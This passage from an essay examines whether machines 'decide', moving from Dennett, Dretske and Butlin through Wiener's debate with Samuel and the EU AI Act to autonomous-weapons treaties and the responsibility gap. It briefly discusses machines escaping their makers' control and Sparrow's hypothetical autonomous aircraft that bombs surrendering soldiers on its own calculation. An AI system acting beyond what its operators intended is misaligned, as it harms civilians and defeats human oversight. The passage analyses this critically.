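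John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, replied to McCarthy in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He thought the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that implies thermostats have beliefs has failed. Searle thought that when people say an automatic door "knows" when to open, they are attributing their own purpose to the door.

Dennett accepted that machines borrow their purposes and argued that people do too. He imagined a drinks machine, built to accept American quarters, that is shipped to Panama. For some years Panama's quarter-balboas had the same size, weight and metal as American quarters, so the machine accepts them as well. Accepting one would be a mistake in America but is what the owner wants in Panama, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Searle could agree about the machine but would insist that a person's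 thoughts mean what they do however anyone uses the person. Dennett thought people were no exception because natural selection had designed brains much as engineers design drinks machines.

Searle's starting point is hard to deny for thermostats, but it helps little with an AI agent, because people disagree about which machines resemble thermostats in the relevant way. Dennett's approach allows comparisons, because it treats a device as deciding more when people gain more by predicting its behavior from its goals. By that measure, a chess program with only hand-written rules decides more than a thermostat that learns its owner's habits, so people who worry mainly about devices that revise their own rules need a different account.

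### Who arranged that cold should turn on the heat

The philosopher Fred Dretske bases his account of behavior in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) on a distinction between two kinds of cause. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the distinction with the thermostat in his own house. When the temperature drops below 68 °F (20 °C), the heater comes on. The drop is the triggering cause, and it explains why the heater comes on at that moment. The structuring cause is that somebody earlier connected the thermostat to the heater, when they might have connected it to the washing machine. This explains why cold turns on the heater at all.

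In an animal that learns, the animal's own past can do the work of the person who did the wiring. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets, and breaks Dretske's account into three conditions:

1. Some state inside the bird goes with a feature of its surroundings. In this case, its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view.
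2. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes with red pellets, which turn out to taste good.

Dretske thought the bird's state then amounts to a belief that there are red pellets in front of it, and that its pecking is a genuine action. In a thermostat, by contrast, a person connected the inner state to the heater.

A thermostat that learns habits seems to belong in the same category as the bird. Suppose a woman turns the dial up at half past six on ten weekday mornings, and on the eleventh the device turns the heat up by itself. The triggering cause is the clock reaching half past six, and the structuring cause is what happened on the previous ten mornings. No engineer chose that time, and the device would have learned a different one in another house.

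Dretske was less sure about machines than this suggests. Butlin notes with surprise that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, on the grounds that nothing can be both artificial and a product of learning. In earlier letters to Dennett, Dretske had allowed that people might build a machine whose states came to have a meaning of their own through its later experience, but not one whose states had such a meaning from the start.

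Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig draw a similar distinction in their widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They define an agent broadly, as anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. They say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own perceptions. One of their examples of low autonomy is the dung beetle, which plugs the entrance of its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away while the beetle is carrying it, the beetle continues to the nest and goes through the motions of plugging the entrance. It acts on an evolved assumption that it still has the ball, and it cannot learn that the assumption has become false.

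Russell and Norvig's definition differs from the official definitions of autonomy, which are mostly based on how closely people supervise a device or whether it can change its goal. Under their definition, a learning thermostat has some autonomy, but a kettle that boils water perfectly at 3,000 metres has none, because its success depends entirely on what its designer knew about steam. Their phrase "to the extent that" makes autonomy a matter of degree, so the definition doesn't support a sharp division between devices that decide and devices that don't.

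### Ludwig's objections

Ludwig thinks Dretske's account of reasons is wrong. He asks the reader to imagine a person who, as everybody knows, came into existence five minutes ago, complete with beliefs and desires. If this person opens a window, we would happily explain that he wanted some fresh air. On Dretske's account that explanation has to refer to a history of learning, and he has none. (Butlin accepts the opposite verdict on a similar case. He thinks that an exact replica of an adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.)

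People also act on the same belief in many ways. Someone who believes you have insulted him may do nothing if he is timid or hit you if he is hot-tempered, and he may react differently next week. If a state becomes a belief by acquiring the function of causing one kind of behaviour, the fact that it is that belief cannot explain all the other behaviour it later causes.

Ludwig's deepest objection concerns the order of events. On Dretske's account, the bird's inner state represents red pellets only once it has acquired the job of causing pecking. By then it already causes pecking, so representing pellets cannot explain how it got the job. It got the job because it correlated with red pellets during the learning period. If Dretske replied that past correlation is enough for representation, almost everything would represent something, since nearly any object that has existed for a while has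 correlated with something else.

These objections are serious for a theory of belief, but they are much less of a problem for a more modest use of the distinction. One can treat whoever or whatever arranged for a given measurement to lead to a given action as the author of the rule, without assuming that the device has beliefs. Ludwig himself uses the distinction between the two kinds of cause freely, and his last objection leaves the history of learning as the explanation. It implies that the man who is five minutes old is not the author of his own habits. That is an odd thing to say about a person, but it is reasonable for a new thermostat.

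The objection about insults still causes some trouble. A shop's AI agent may answer the same complaint with a refund on Monday and a letter to the courier on Friday, because its instructions or notes have changed. Its response depends on the developers' training data, the shopkeeper's instructions and the agent's earlier results, so the link between complaint and action has no single author.

Authorship is also mixed in simpler devices. The thermostat's timetable came from ten mornings of dial-turning, but an engineer had designed the thermostat to learn from them. Those mornings are mostly a record of what the woman did, so she wrote much of the rule, though she never meant to write one and might be annoyed if the heat came on during her holiday. Dretske's distinction is therefore still useful for dividing up the authorship of a rule, but it is rarely grounds for attributing the whole rule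 to the device.

### Rules that devices learned before release

The developers of the fruit-sorting camera froze its learned rule, but freezing a rule does not change how it came about, so by Dretske's test the rule is still a product of training. Russell and Norvig's definition gives a less definite answer. The rule depends on more than the designers' knowledge of apples, but the designers chose every photograph, so it is debatable whether the photographs count as the camera's own perceptions.

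Butlin prefers to judge whether a system is an agent by how it came to produce its actions. By that standard, a system whose developers have frozen it, so that it no longer learns, can still be an agent, because its past learning continues to explain what it does. If an agent were instead defined as something that can still learn, a system would stop being one when its developers froze it.

But Butlin does not think that all learned systems qualify. AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, meets all three of Dretske's conditions. During training it received an image, guessed its category, compared the guess with the correct label, and adjusted its numbers slightly. A pattern inside it came to occur with pictures of pandas, and for that reason came to produce the answer "panda". Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue any goal. Butlin's explanation is that its answers had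 no effect on which picture came next, so it never learned to do one thing for the sake of another.

A system can learn this through reinforcement learning, in which it receives points for what it does instead of correct answers. Suppose a heating controller earns 10 points if the house is warm when the owner comes home at six, and loses 1 point if it runs the heater from five. A common method called Q-learning keeps an estimate, *Q*, of the points that each action will eventually bring. After each action, the system corrects the estimate by

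*R* + *γQ*′ − *Q*,

where *R* is the points it has just received, *Q*′ is its estimate for the best action in the situation it has now reached, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later points count for less. Let *γ* be 0.9, start every estimate at 0, and apply each correction in full. The first time the controller tries heating at five, the correction is −1 + 0 − 0, so the estimate falls to −1. At six it earns 10 points, and its estimate for having a warm house at six rises to 10. The next time it tries heating at five, the correction is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − (−1) = 9, which raises the estimate from −1 to 8. Leaving the heater off is still worth 0, so from then on the controller prefers to heat at five, at an immediate cost, because of what this makes possible at six.

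Butlin proposes that a system is an agent only if it has learned through a process that is sensitive to the consequences of its actions. A program that plans many steps ahead using a map its programmers supplied doesn't count, because it has learned nothing. In 2022 he also excluded language models trained only to predict the next word. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train many models on tasks with several steps, and the AI agents built on those models may well pass his test.

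Butlin's account has an odd consequence, which he accepts. An engineer could record what the heating controller does in every situation, then train a second program to copy the record, as AlexNet learned to copy labels. If the engineer then stops both from learning further, they will behave identically, but Butlin would call only the original an agent because of how it acquired its rule. The owner could not tell them apart by watching the heating and would need the same safeguards against either.

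### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) entirely rejected the common view that a machine can only do what its makers put into it. Ada Lovelace had expressed a version of this view in 1843, when she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could not originate anything. Wiener thought the view led people to assume that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

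Wiener argued that even if people can eventually understand any machine they build, they may do so long after it has finished its task. A driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before he can stop the car. People therefore need to know in time that they should stop a machine, as well as have the power to stop it. Wiener compared their position with locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the patient falls because the nerves do not report the position of the limbs.

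Wiener also argued that when people cannot intervene in time, they need to make sure beforehand that the goal they have given a machine is what they truly want. If a factory's machines have instructions to make as many bottles as possible, the owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener feared something similar in war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules and destroy the country.

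Neither argument depends on learning. The bottle factory could run on fixed automation, and MCAS pushed an aircraft's nose down faster than some crews could work out what was happening. But Wiener thought learning made matters worse, because the programmer no longer understands many of the steps the machine takes to reach its conclusions. His example was a program at IBM that learned to play checkers and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He wrote that such machines escape the completely effective control of their makers.

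The programmer was Arthur Samuel, who published a refutation in the same journal four months later. In the passages quoted on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. He argues that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion too. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified.

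Samuel's own program is the best test of his argument. As Samuel described it in the IBM Journal in July 1959, it looked at least three moves ahead and gave each position it could reach a score:

score = piece advantage + *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>16</sub>*x*<sub>16</sub>.

Each *x* measured some feature of the board, and each *w* was a weight, positive for features the program treated as good and negative for those it treated as bad. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. After each move, it compared its earlier score for the position with a better estimate from looking further ahead. If the earlier score had been too low, features that had counted in the position's favour tended to gain weight. The program also gave a mark to whichever feature had been least useful, and replaced any feature that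 collected eight marks with one from the reserve list.

In an early series of 28 games, the program discarded and replaced 29 features. At least 20 features had the largest weight at some time, and two returned to the top of the list with their signs reversed, so the program now penalized what it had previously rewarded.

Samuel kept control of one term, the piece advantage, which compares the number of pieces on each side. He called it, in effect, one of the instructions that define the machine's task. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to become better at losing its pieces. He had also written the learning procedure. In that sense, as he told Wiener, everything the program did followed from what he had put into it.

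Samuel had written in 1959 that the correct signs and relative weights of the features were "unknown and unspecified", so it would be strange to say that he intended a particular weight to be negative. Someone who asks a fishmonger for whatever is fresh and gets mackerel intended to buy fish but did not choose mackerel. Samuel likewise intended the program to find good weights but did not choose them. His phrase about subsidiary intentions applies to those weights only if everything that follows from an instruction counts as part of what the person giving it meant.

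Samuel and Wiener were largely arguing about different things. Samuel was right that his checkers program showed no sign of a will, but Wiener's warning didn't depend on will or magic. A programmer can lose effective control of a machine by failing to foresee the result of a long calculation. Samuel still had considerable control over this program. It usually took about 30 seconds to choose a move, he could restore an earlier set of weights by hand, and the worst it could do was lose a game.

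### Where the EU draws the line

If a law applies only to certain machines, lawmakers have to define which ones. The EU's AI Act covers an "AI system", which Article 3(1) defines by seven elements. The element that most distinguishes AI systems from other machines is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, excludes systems based on rules defined only by people.

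This definition is close to the test of authorship derived from Dretske and gives the same results for some devices. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that inferring covers how developers built the system as well as what it does in use. A spam filter that learned from labelled emails therefore counts as an AI system, while a database search for everyone who bought a certain product last month does not. A system that stops learning before release still counts, because the definition says only that a system "may" adapt after release.

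Other examples in the same guidelines fit the test badly.

| System | Where its rule came from | Does the Commission count it as AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Labelled emails | Yes |
| Early expert system for medical diagnosis | Rules and facts from human experts | Yes |
| Chess program that searches ahead without learning | Programmers | No |
| Forecast that tomorrow will be as warm as last week's average | Temperature records and a simple formula | No |

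An expert system such as MYCIN, which advised on antibiotics, consists largely of rules that people wrote. The Commission counts such systems as AI because they combine their rules to draw conclusions about new patients. But the chess program also combines rules that people wrote to reach moves nobody wrote down. It uses minimax, a method that assumes the opponent will always make the best reply, as did Samuel's checkers program. The Commission excludes the chess program as a "classical heuristic", even though it lists search methods among the techniques that make something AI. Elsewhere it mentions "non-AI" expert systems in medical devices without explaining how they differ from the ones it counts as AI.

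The weather forecast is an equally awkward case. It changes every day with new data, while the spam filter may never change again, yet the Commission excludes the forecast because its performance is so basic. The Commission also excludes some systems based on long-established methods, such as linear or logistic regression, and treats many years of settled use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. But how long people have used a method does not show who wrote a particular rule.

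Critics had foreseen some of these problems. In a response to the Commission's consultation in late 2024, the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers, proposed weighing several factors, including how much data or expert knowledge went into a system and how much new know-how it creates in use. This would have openly treated being an AI system as a matter of degree. In January 2025 a coalition of civil-society groups, including European Digital Rights, warned that companies might escape the law by converting a learned system into written rules that did the same thing and carried the same risks. They cited SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that looked simple but did great harm.

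The second criticism applies to the whole approach. The Act probably wouldn't cover Robodebt's division by 26, but it does cover many harmless spam filters. In the Act's defence, few of its obligations depend on the definition alone. The European Commission points out that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, because these apply mainly to risky uses. The guidelines are also not binding, and the Commission asks people not to apply the definition mechanically. But the Act's rules for AI systems don't apply to a system outside the definition, however risky its use, so regulating it is left to other laws, such as the GDPR, which restricts automated decisions.

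### Human control without a difference in kind

The case for a difference in kind between devices that decide and devices that only measure and act is weak. The best candidate is whether a device's rule came from its own history, but in most of the devices that matter, engineers, users and data all contribute to the rule. If so, whether a device really decides cannot settle how much control people need over it. A manufacturer cannot avoid scrutiny by showing that people wrote every line of the rule, and a thermostat does not need constant supervision just because, in McCarthy's limited sense, it decides that the room is cold.

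Some arguments for reserving decisions for people are harder to make if one accepts Dennett's gradual scale. Weizenbaum, for example, held that computers can decide but cannot choose, and a critic can ask where on the scale choosing begins. Feinberg's point about punishment doesn't depend on whether software can choose. Even if software decides in every sense that a person does, the condemnation has to come from the community that the offender wronged.

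Authorship still matters for control, but it has to be judged separately for each part of a device. Samuel wrote his program's goal, its list of features and its learning procedure, but the program set the weights by playing games. He could have kept more control, for instance by forbidding the program to reverse the sign of a weight, or given up more by letting it invent its own features, though he had not found a satisfactory way to do that.

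If Samuel had copied the final weights onto paper and typed them into a second program that could not learn, the two programs would play identically. The first would probably be an AI system under the EU's definition and the second might not be, but an opponent would have the same reasons for caution with both. Samuel could also explain why a certain weight was negative no better for the second program than for the first.

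## Whether anyone can foresee what the device will do and answer for it

A person can know a device's rule perfectly and still not know what the device will do, because that also depends on what it encounters. One example is the M14, a small plastic American landmine from the 1950s with a dished spring under its lid. When a foot puts roughly 9 to 16 kilograms of weight on the lid, the spring snaps inside out and drives a pin into the detonator, much as the disc in a kettle flips and cuts the current. The mine and the kettle each have one sensor, one threshold and one action, and neither changes its rule in use.

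Someone who switches on a kettle knows which water will boil and roughly when. A soldier who lays an M14 landmine knows what it will do to whoever treads on it, but not who that will be or when. It may be an enemy soldier the same night or, thirty years later, a four-year-old, who at about 16 kilograms is heavy enough to set it off. The Landmine Monitor, a yearly count by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recorded 5,757 people killed or injured by mines and leftover explosives in 2023. Civilians made up 84% of the victims whose status was known.

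Whether a rule is fixed is therefore a separate question from whether the user can foresee its results, and weapons exist or can be imagined for every combination of answers.

| | User can largely foresee what it will hit | User cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Rule stays fixed | Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles on the open sea | Landmine |
| Rule changes in use | Missile whose autopilot adjusts itself on the way to a ship that its operator chose | Drone that searches a town for hours and revises its own idea of what a target looks like |

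A device's action depends on its rule and on what its sensor detects. To foresee the action, the user has to know the rule and something about what the sensor will detect. The soldier with the M14 knows the rule exactly but almost nothing about what the sensor will detect. In an adaptive system, the rule also depends on the device's history, so the user has one more thing to find out. This matters little for the missile, because every setting its autopilot might reach still takes it to the same ship.

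People can reduce the uncertainty about *x* without changing the rule. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a civilian will step on a particular mine. Over 20 years the chance is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. If the mine destroys itself after 30 days, the chance falls to about 0.4%, although its trigger works as before. Governments adopted a limit of this kind in 1996, in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. At least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

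### The Red Cross's definition

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, classifies weapons by what the user knows and chooses. The ICRC (2021) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, its sensors trigger each strike when something matches a "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a type of military vehicle. The user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

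This definition does not mention learning or AI, so it includes mines. The ICRC noted in 2021 that people had described mines as crude autonomous weapons, and its *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026) calls them "unsophisticated" ones. The definition excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target a person has already picked. It also excludes software that only recommends targets. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) makes the same distinction for Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli army used to identify supposed targets in Gaza.

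An artillery crew chooses which building to shell and when, so it can look first, and its information may be only minutes old when the shell lands, though it too may not know who is inside. The ICRC argues that a commander using an autonomous weapon has to judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. This is feasible for a gun that protects a ship from missiles for ten minutes, but for a drone that spends six hours over a town, the commander would have to consider every vehicle that might drive past.

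The ICRC separates two sources of unpredictability, which correspond to the input *x* and the rule *f*. Every autonomous weapon has the first, because its user does not know what will trigger it. Machine learning can add the second, because people may be unable to explain how the weapon picks its targets in any setting. This can happen even if the learned rule never changes, and a weapon that keeps learning after activation is harder still to predict.

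The ICRC wants a treaty that would:

- prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain;
- prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly;
- restrict all others to certain kinds of target, to a limited time, area and number of strikes, and to places without civilians, and require a person to supervise them who can step in and switch them off.

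ICRC (2026) says it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons. Ships and tanks already use some to shoot down incoming missiles, mostly under limits like those in the last item. In terms of the five views, the ICRC wants people to set limits for most of these weapons and to make any decision to attack a person themselves.

The ban on targeting people rests partly on dignity, but the ICRC also argues that a person's status is hard to foresee. A soldier who is a lawful target at noon may be wounded or trying to surrender five minutes later, and the law then protects him. People surrender in so many ways that no target profile could cover them all. Objects vary less, but some pose the same problem. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians.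 A weapon that still treats it as a target will kill its passengers. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships.

Supporters of autonomous weapons say that they could obey the laws of war better than people do. The ICRC replies that people use the weapon in both cases, so the comparison should be between people who pick the targets they attack and people who do not. It says that attacking targets nobody has picked always makes the effects harder to control. The ICRC's comparison is fair, but its conclusion does not follow from the definition of an autonomous weapon alone. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had picked the building themselves, mistaking it for another. A weapon that could attack only radars would not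 have hit it. The ICRC's case is strongest where targets and civilians look alike, and much weaker at sea.

### The American directive and the UN draft

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon almost as the ICRC does, but it excludes mines, whose users cannot foresee at all who the victims will be.

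The directive does not say how much judgement is appropriate, and American officials have argued that the right amount varies with the weapon and the situation. It does require testers to show that a weapon works as its users expect in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for further instructions. If machine learning changes how it operates, it must go through testing again. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive allows them to approve weapons that target people.

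A UN group of government experts working under the CCW has drafted elements for a possible international agreement. The July 2026 draft would prohibit using an autonomous weapon when people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. This is close to the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. The draft also requires human judgement and control, lists measures for achieving them, and calls for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, but regretted that it did not ban targeting people and no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature. It wanted both provisions added so that the text would do more than restate existing law.

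| | ICRC's proposals | US directive (2023) | UN experts' draft (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must people be able to do? | Understand, predict and explain how the weapon works and what it does | Exercise "appropriate" judgement | Anticipate and limit the effects, with human judgement and control |
| Landmines | Counts them as simple autonomous weapons | Excludes them | The CCW already has separate rules on mines |
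| Learning in use | Prohibited if it makes the weapon unpredictable | Allowed, with new tests after changes | Allowed if the weapon stays adequately predictable and explainable |
| Attacks on people | Prohibited | Allowed after senior review | No specific ban |
| Legal force | A proposal | Binds the US military | None yet |

All three treat learning as one thing that can make a weapon hard to predict, but none rejects a weapon merely because its rule changes. The ICRC's proposed wording on people would cover any autonomous weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, whether it is a pressure plate or a drone with a neural network. The same phrase appears in the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Convention.

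### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to Prompt Media, without saying whether the eventual agreement should be legally binding. That question went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which began on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted the conference to give negotiators one year to write a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The conference instead gave the expert group two more years. The Turkish news channel Anews reports that the group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply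 to autonomous weapons, together with other possible measures. In 2028 it will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

The conference thus refused to commit to a binding treaty, though it did not rule one out. Reports differ on whether the result counts as negotiations. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) says the countries opened formal negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked negotiations and that the talks will simply continue. The mandate's verb, "elaborate", could support either description. Disputes over procedure also kept the conference from its ordinary task of reviewing how countries apply the convention.

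The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. ABC Color reports that Russia, the United States and Israel were the main obstacles and opposed a binding result. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times. Stop Killer Robots complained that it and other observers were shut out of many of the discussions, so outsiders cannot easily check how much each country contributed to the outcome.

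Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but admitted that it could be seen as a glass half full or half empty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It also said that worries about autonomous weapons had grown during the year, as AI systems proved able to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put civilians at risk.

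Supporters of a treaty are in the majority. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 had backed a call for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had pointed out in August that a majority of the CCW's parties, 65 or more, could convene a negotiating conference open to every country. The General Assembly could also start talks.

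In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed only to restrict landmines, so a group of governments led by Canada negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention and finished it the next year. More than 150 countries belong to it, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left since late 2025 because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated in the same way could set a standard quickly, but it might not bind the countries furthest ahead in building them.

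### Matthias and Sparrow on the responsibility gap

The countries in these talks agreed in 2019 that people remain accountable for using weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Some philosophers doubt that a person can always fairly be blamed for harm a device causes, and they call this problem a responsibility gap.

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument, which is about learning machines in general, goes as follows:

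1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They have to know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives in the light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer answers if the machine departs from its specification, and the operator answers for how he or she uses it.
3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rule, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can in principle predict all its later behaviour.
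4. For some of what it does, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.
5. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is to blame.

Matthias thought that programmers had lost control in stages, first when neural networks replaced rules they could read, and then when machines began to learn by trial and error while in use, which makes some errors during use unavoidable. He based his idea of control on Fischer and Ravizza's book, which supporters of the fifth view later used to argue that people can stay in control of machines whose rules they did not write.

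Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. It has not malfunctioned. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it.
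2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. Besides, an autonomous system will make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged, and to blame them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because the machine chose the target and the officer's orders did not determine its choice.
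4. The machine is not responsible, because to hold someone responsible is to be able to punish them, and a machine cannot suffer.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so it would be wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compared the weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for adults to control him fully but is too young to bear the blame himself. His argument needs a machine that is similarly in between. If the aircraft is simple enough, the officer who sent it is responsible, as with any other weapon, and if it is enough like a person, it might deserve punishment itself. Dennett's gradual scale may have no clear point at which a machine stops being simple enough for the officer to answer for it.

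The landmine casts doubt on Matthias's first premise. The soldier who laid the M14 did not know who would step on it or when, and thirty years later he had no choice to make about it. If responsibility required knowing who and when, he would be blameless too, which few people would accept. He knew the kind of harm the mine would do, and that seems to be enough. Matthias could answer that the soldier at least knew the mine's rule, while the owner of a learning machine does not know the machine's. This difference is real, but it leaves a responsibility gap only for kinds of harm that nobody could reasonably have expected.

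### Answering for the release

One reply to both philosophers is that people answer for having released a device they could not predict. They decided to release it while they still had control, and the fifth view's tracing condition applies to such earlier decisions. Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), argues that what looks like a weapon's own decision is really the work of the people who designed and deployed it.

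People often reason this way about learning software. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned partly from the people who talked to it. Users soon got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it down within a day. No engineer could have predicted a particular message, but Microsoft apologised and accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing that this could happen.

The reply works at least as well for a landmine. The soldier who lays it knows he cannot tell who will set it off, so he cannot claim later that it surprised him. The reply also deals with much of Sparrow's example. If the programmers warned the army that the aircraft might bomb surrendering soldiers, then the officer who sent it where soldiers might surrender took that risk knowingly.

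Holding officers responsible only for releasing a device raises two difficulties. Suppose two officers send out identical aircraft on the same day after identical checks. One aircraft kills surrendering soldiers and the other returns without firing. The officers would be equally to blame, but the dead soldiers' families want somebody to answer for the killings. Courts would also find it hard to convict an officer on this basis, since the International Criminal Court generally convicts people only for what they intended or knew would happen in the ordinary course of events, and an officer who merely took a risk may have neither intended the killings nor known they would happen.

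The second difficulty is that releasing an unpredictable device is not always wrong. An insulin pump that revises its own doses may give a harmful dose that nobody could have expected. If its makers tested it carefully and patients do better with it than without it, they did nothing wrong by releasing it. This reply therefore justifies blaming someone only when the release was careless, and careful releases are left to the other two replies.

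### Paying without being to blame

Strict liability makes someone pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. English judges applied it in 1868 to a mill owner whose new reservoir had flooded a neighbour's mine, although he himself had not been careless. A revised EU directive on defective products covers goods sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning. Victims must still show that the product was defective, but not that anyone was at fault.

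Strict liability can make a manufacturer more careful even about faults it cannot foresee. Suppose it earns £80 on each device before paying for any harm, and one device in 1,000 does £100,000 of harm, an average of £100 per device. Extra tests costing £50 per device would reduce the risk to one in 10,000, and the average harm to £10. If the manufacturer is liable for the harm, the tests turn a loss of £20 per device into a profit of £20.

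| | Profit per device without extra tests | Profit per device with extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| Maker pays only if someone proves it was careless, and nobody can | £80 | £30 |
| Maker always pays | −£20 | £20 |

The manufacturer does better to run the tests if it must pay whenever its device causes harm, but to skip them if it pays only when someone proves carelessness. It does not need to know how a particular device will fail, as long as it or its insurer can estimate how often devices fail.

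The 1996 protocol on landmines makes each country responsible for all the mines it has used and requires it to clear them, whether or not the soldiers who laid them were careless. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes a comparable rule for autonomous weapons, under which countries would pay for serious violations of the laws of war even where no individual is guilty of a crime. At present, a civilian injured in a foreign war can rarely sue the army that injured her.

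But strict liability does not identify anyone to blame, as Sparrow's first premise required. John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), argues that wronged people look for somebody who deserves punishment, and that compensation does not satisfy them. If nobody deserves it, they may blame a scapegoat, such as a junior operator. This is a reason to be careful about insisting that someone must always be to blame, because doing so may lead people to punish the innocent.

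### Harms for which nobody is to blame

Others agree that the gap exists but think it is acceptable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), compare autonomous weapons with other products of engineering. No bridge is perfectly safe, so society decides how much risk to tolerate. If engineers meet that standard and a bridge still collapses, perhaps nobody is to blame. People are still responsible for setting the standard and meeting it.

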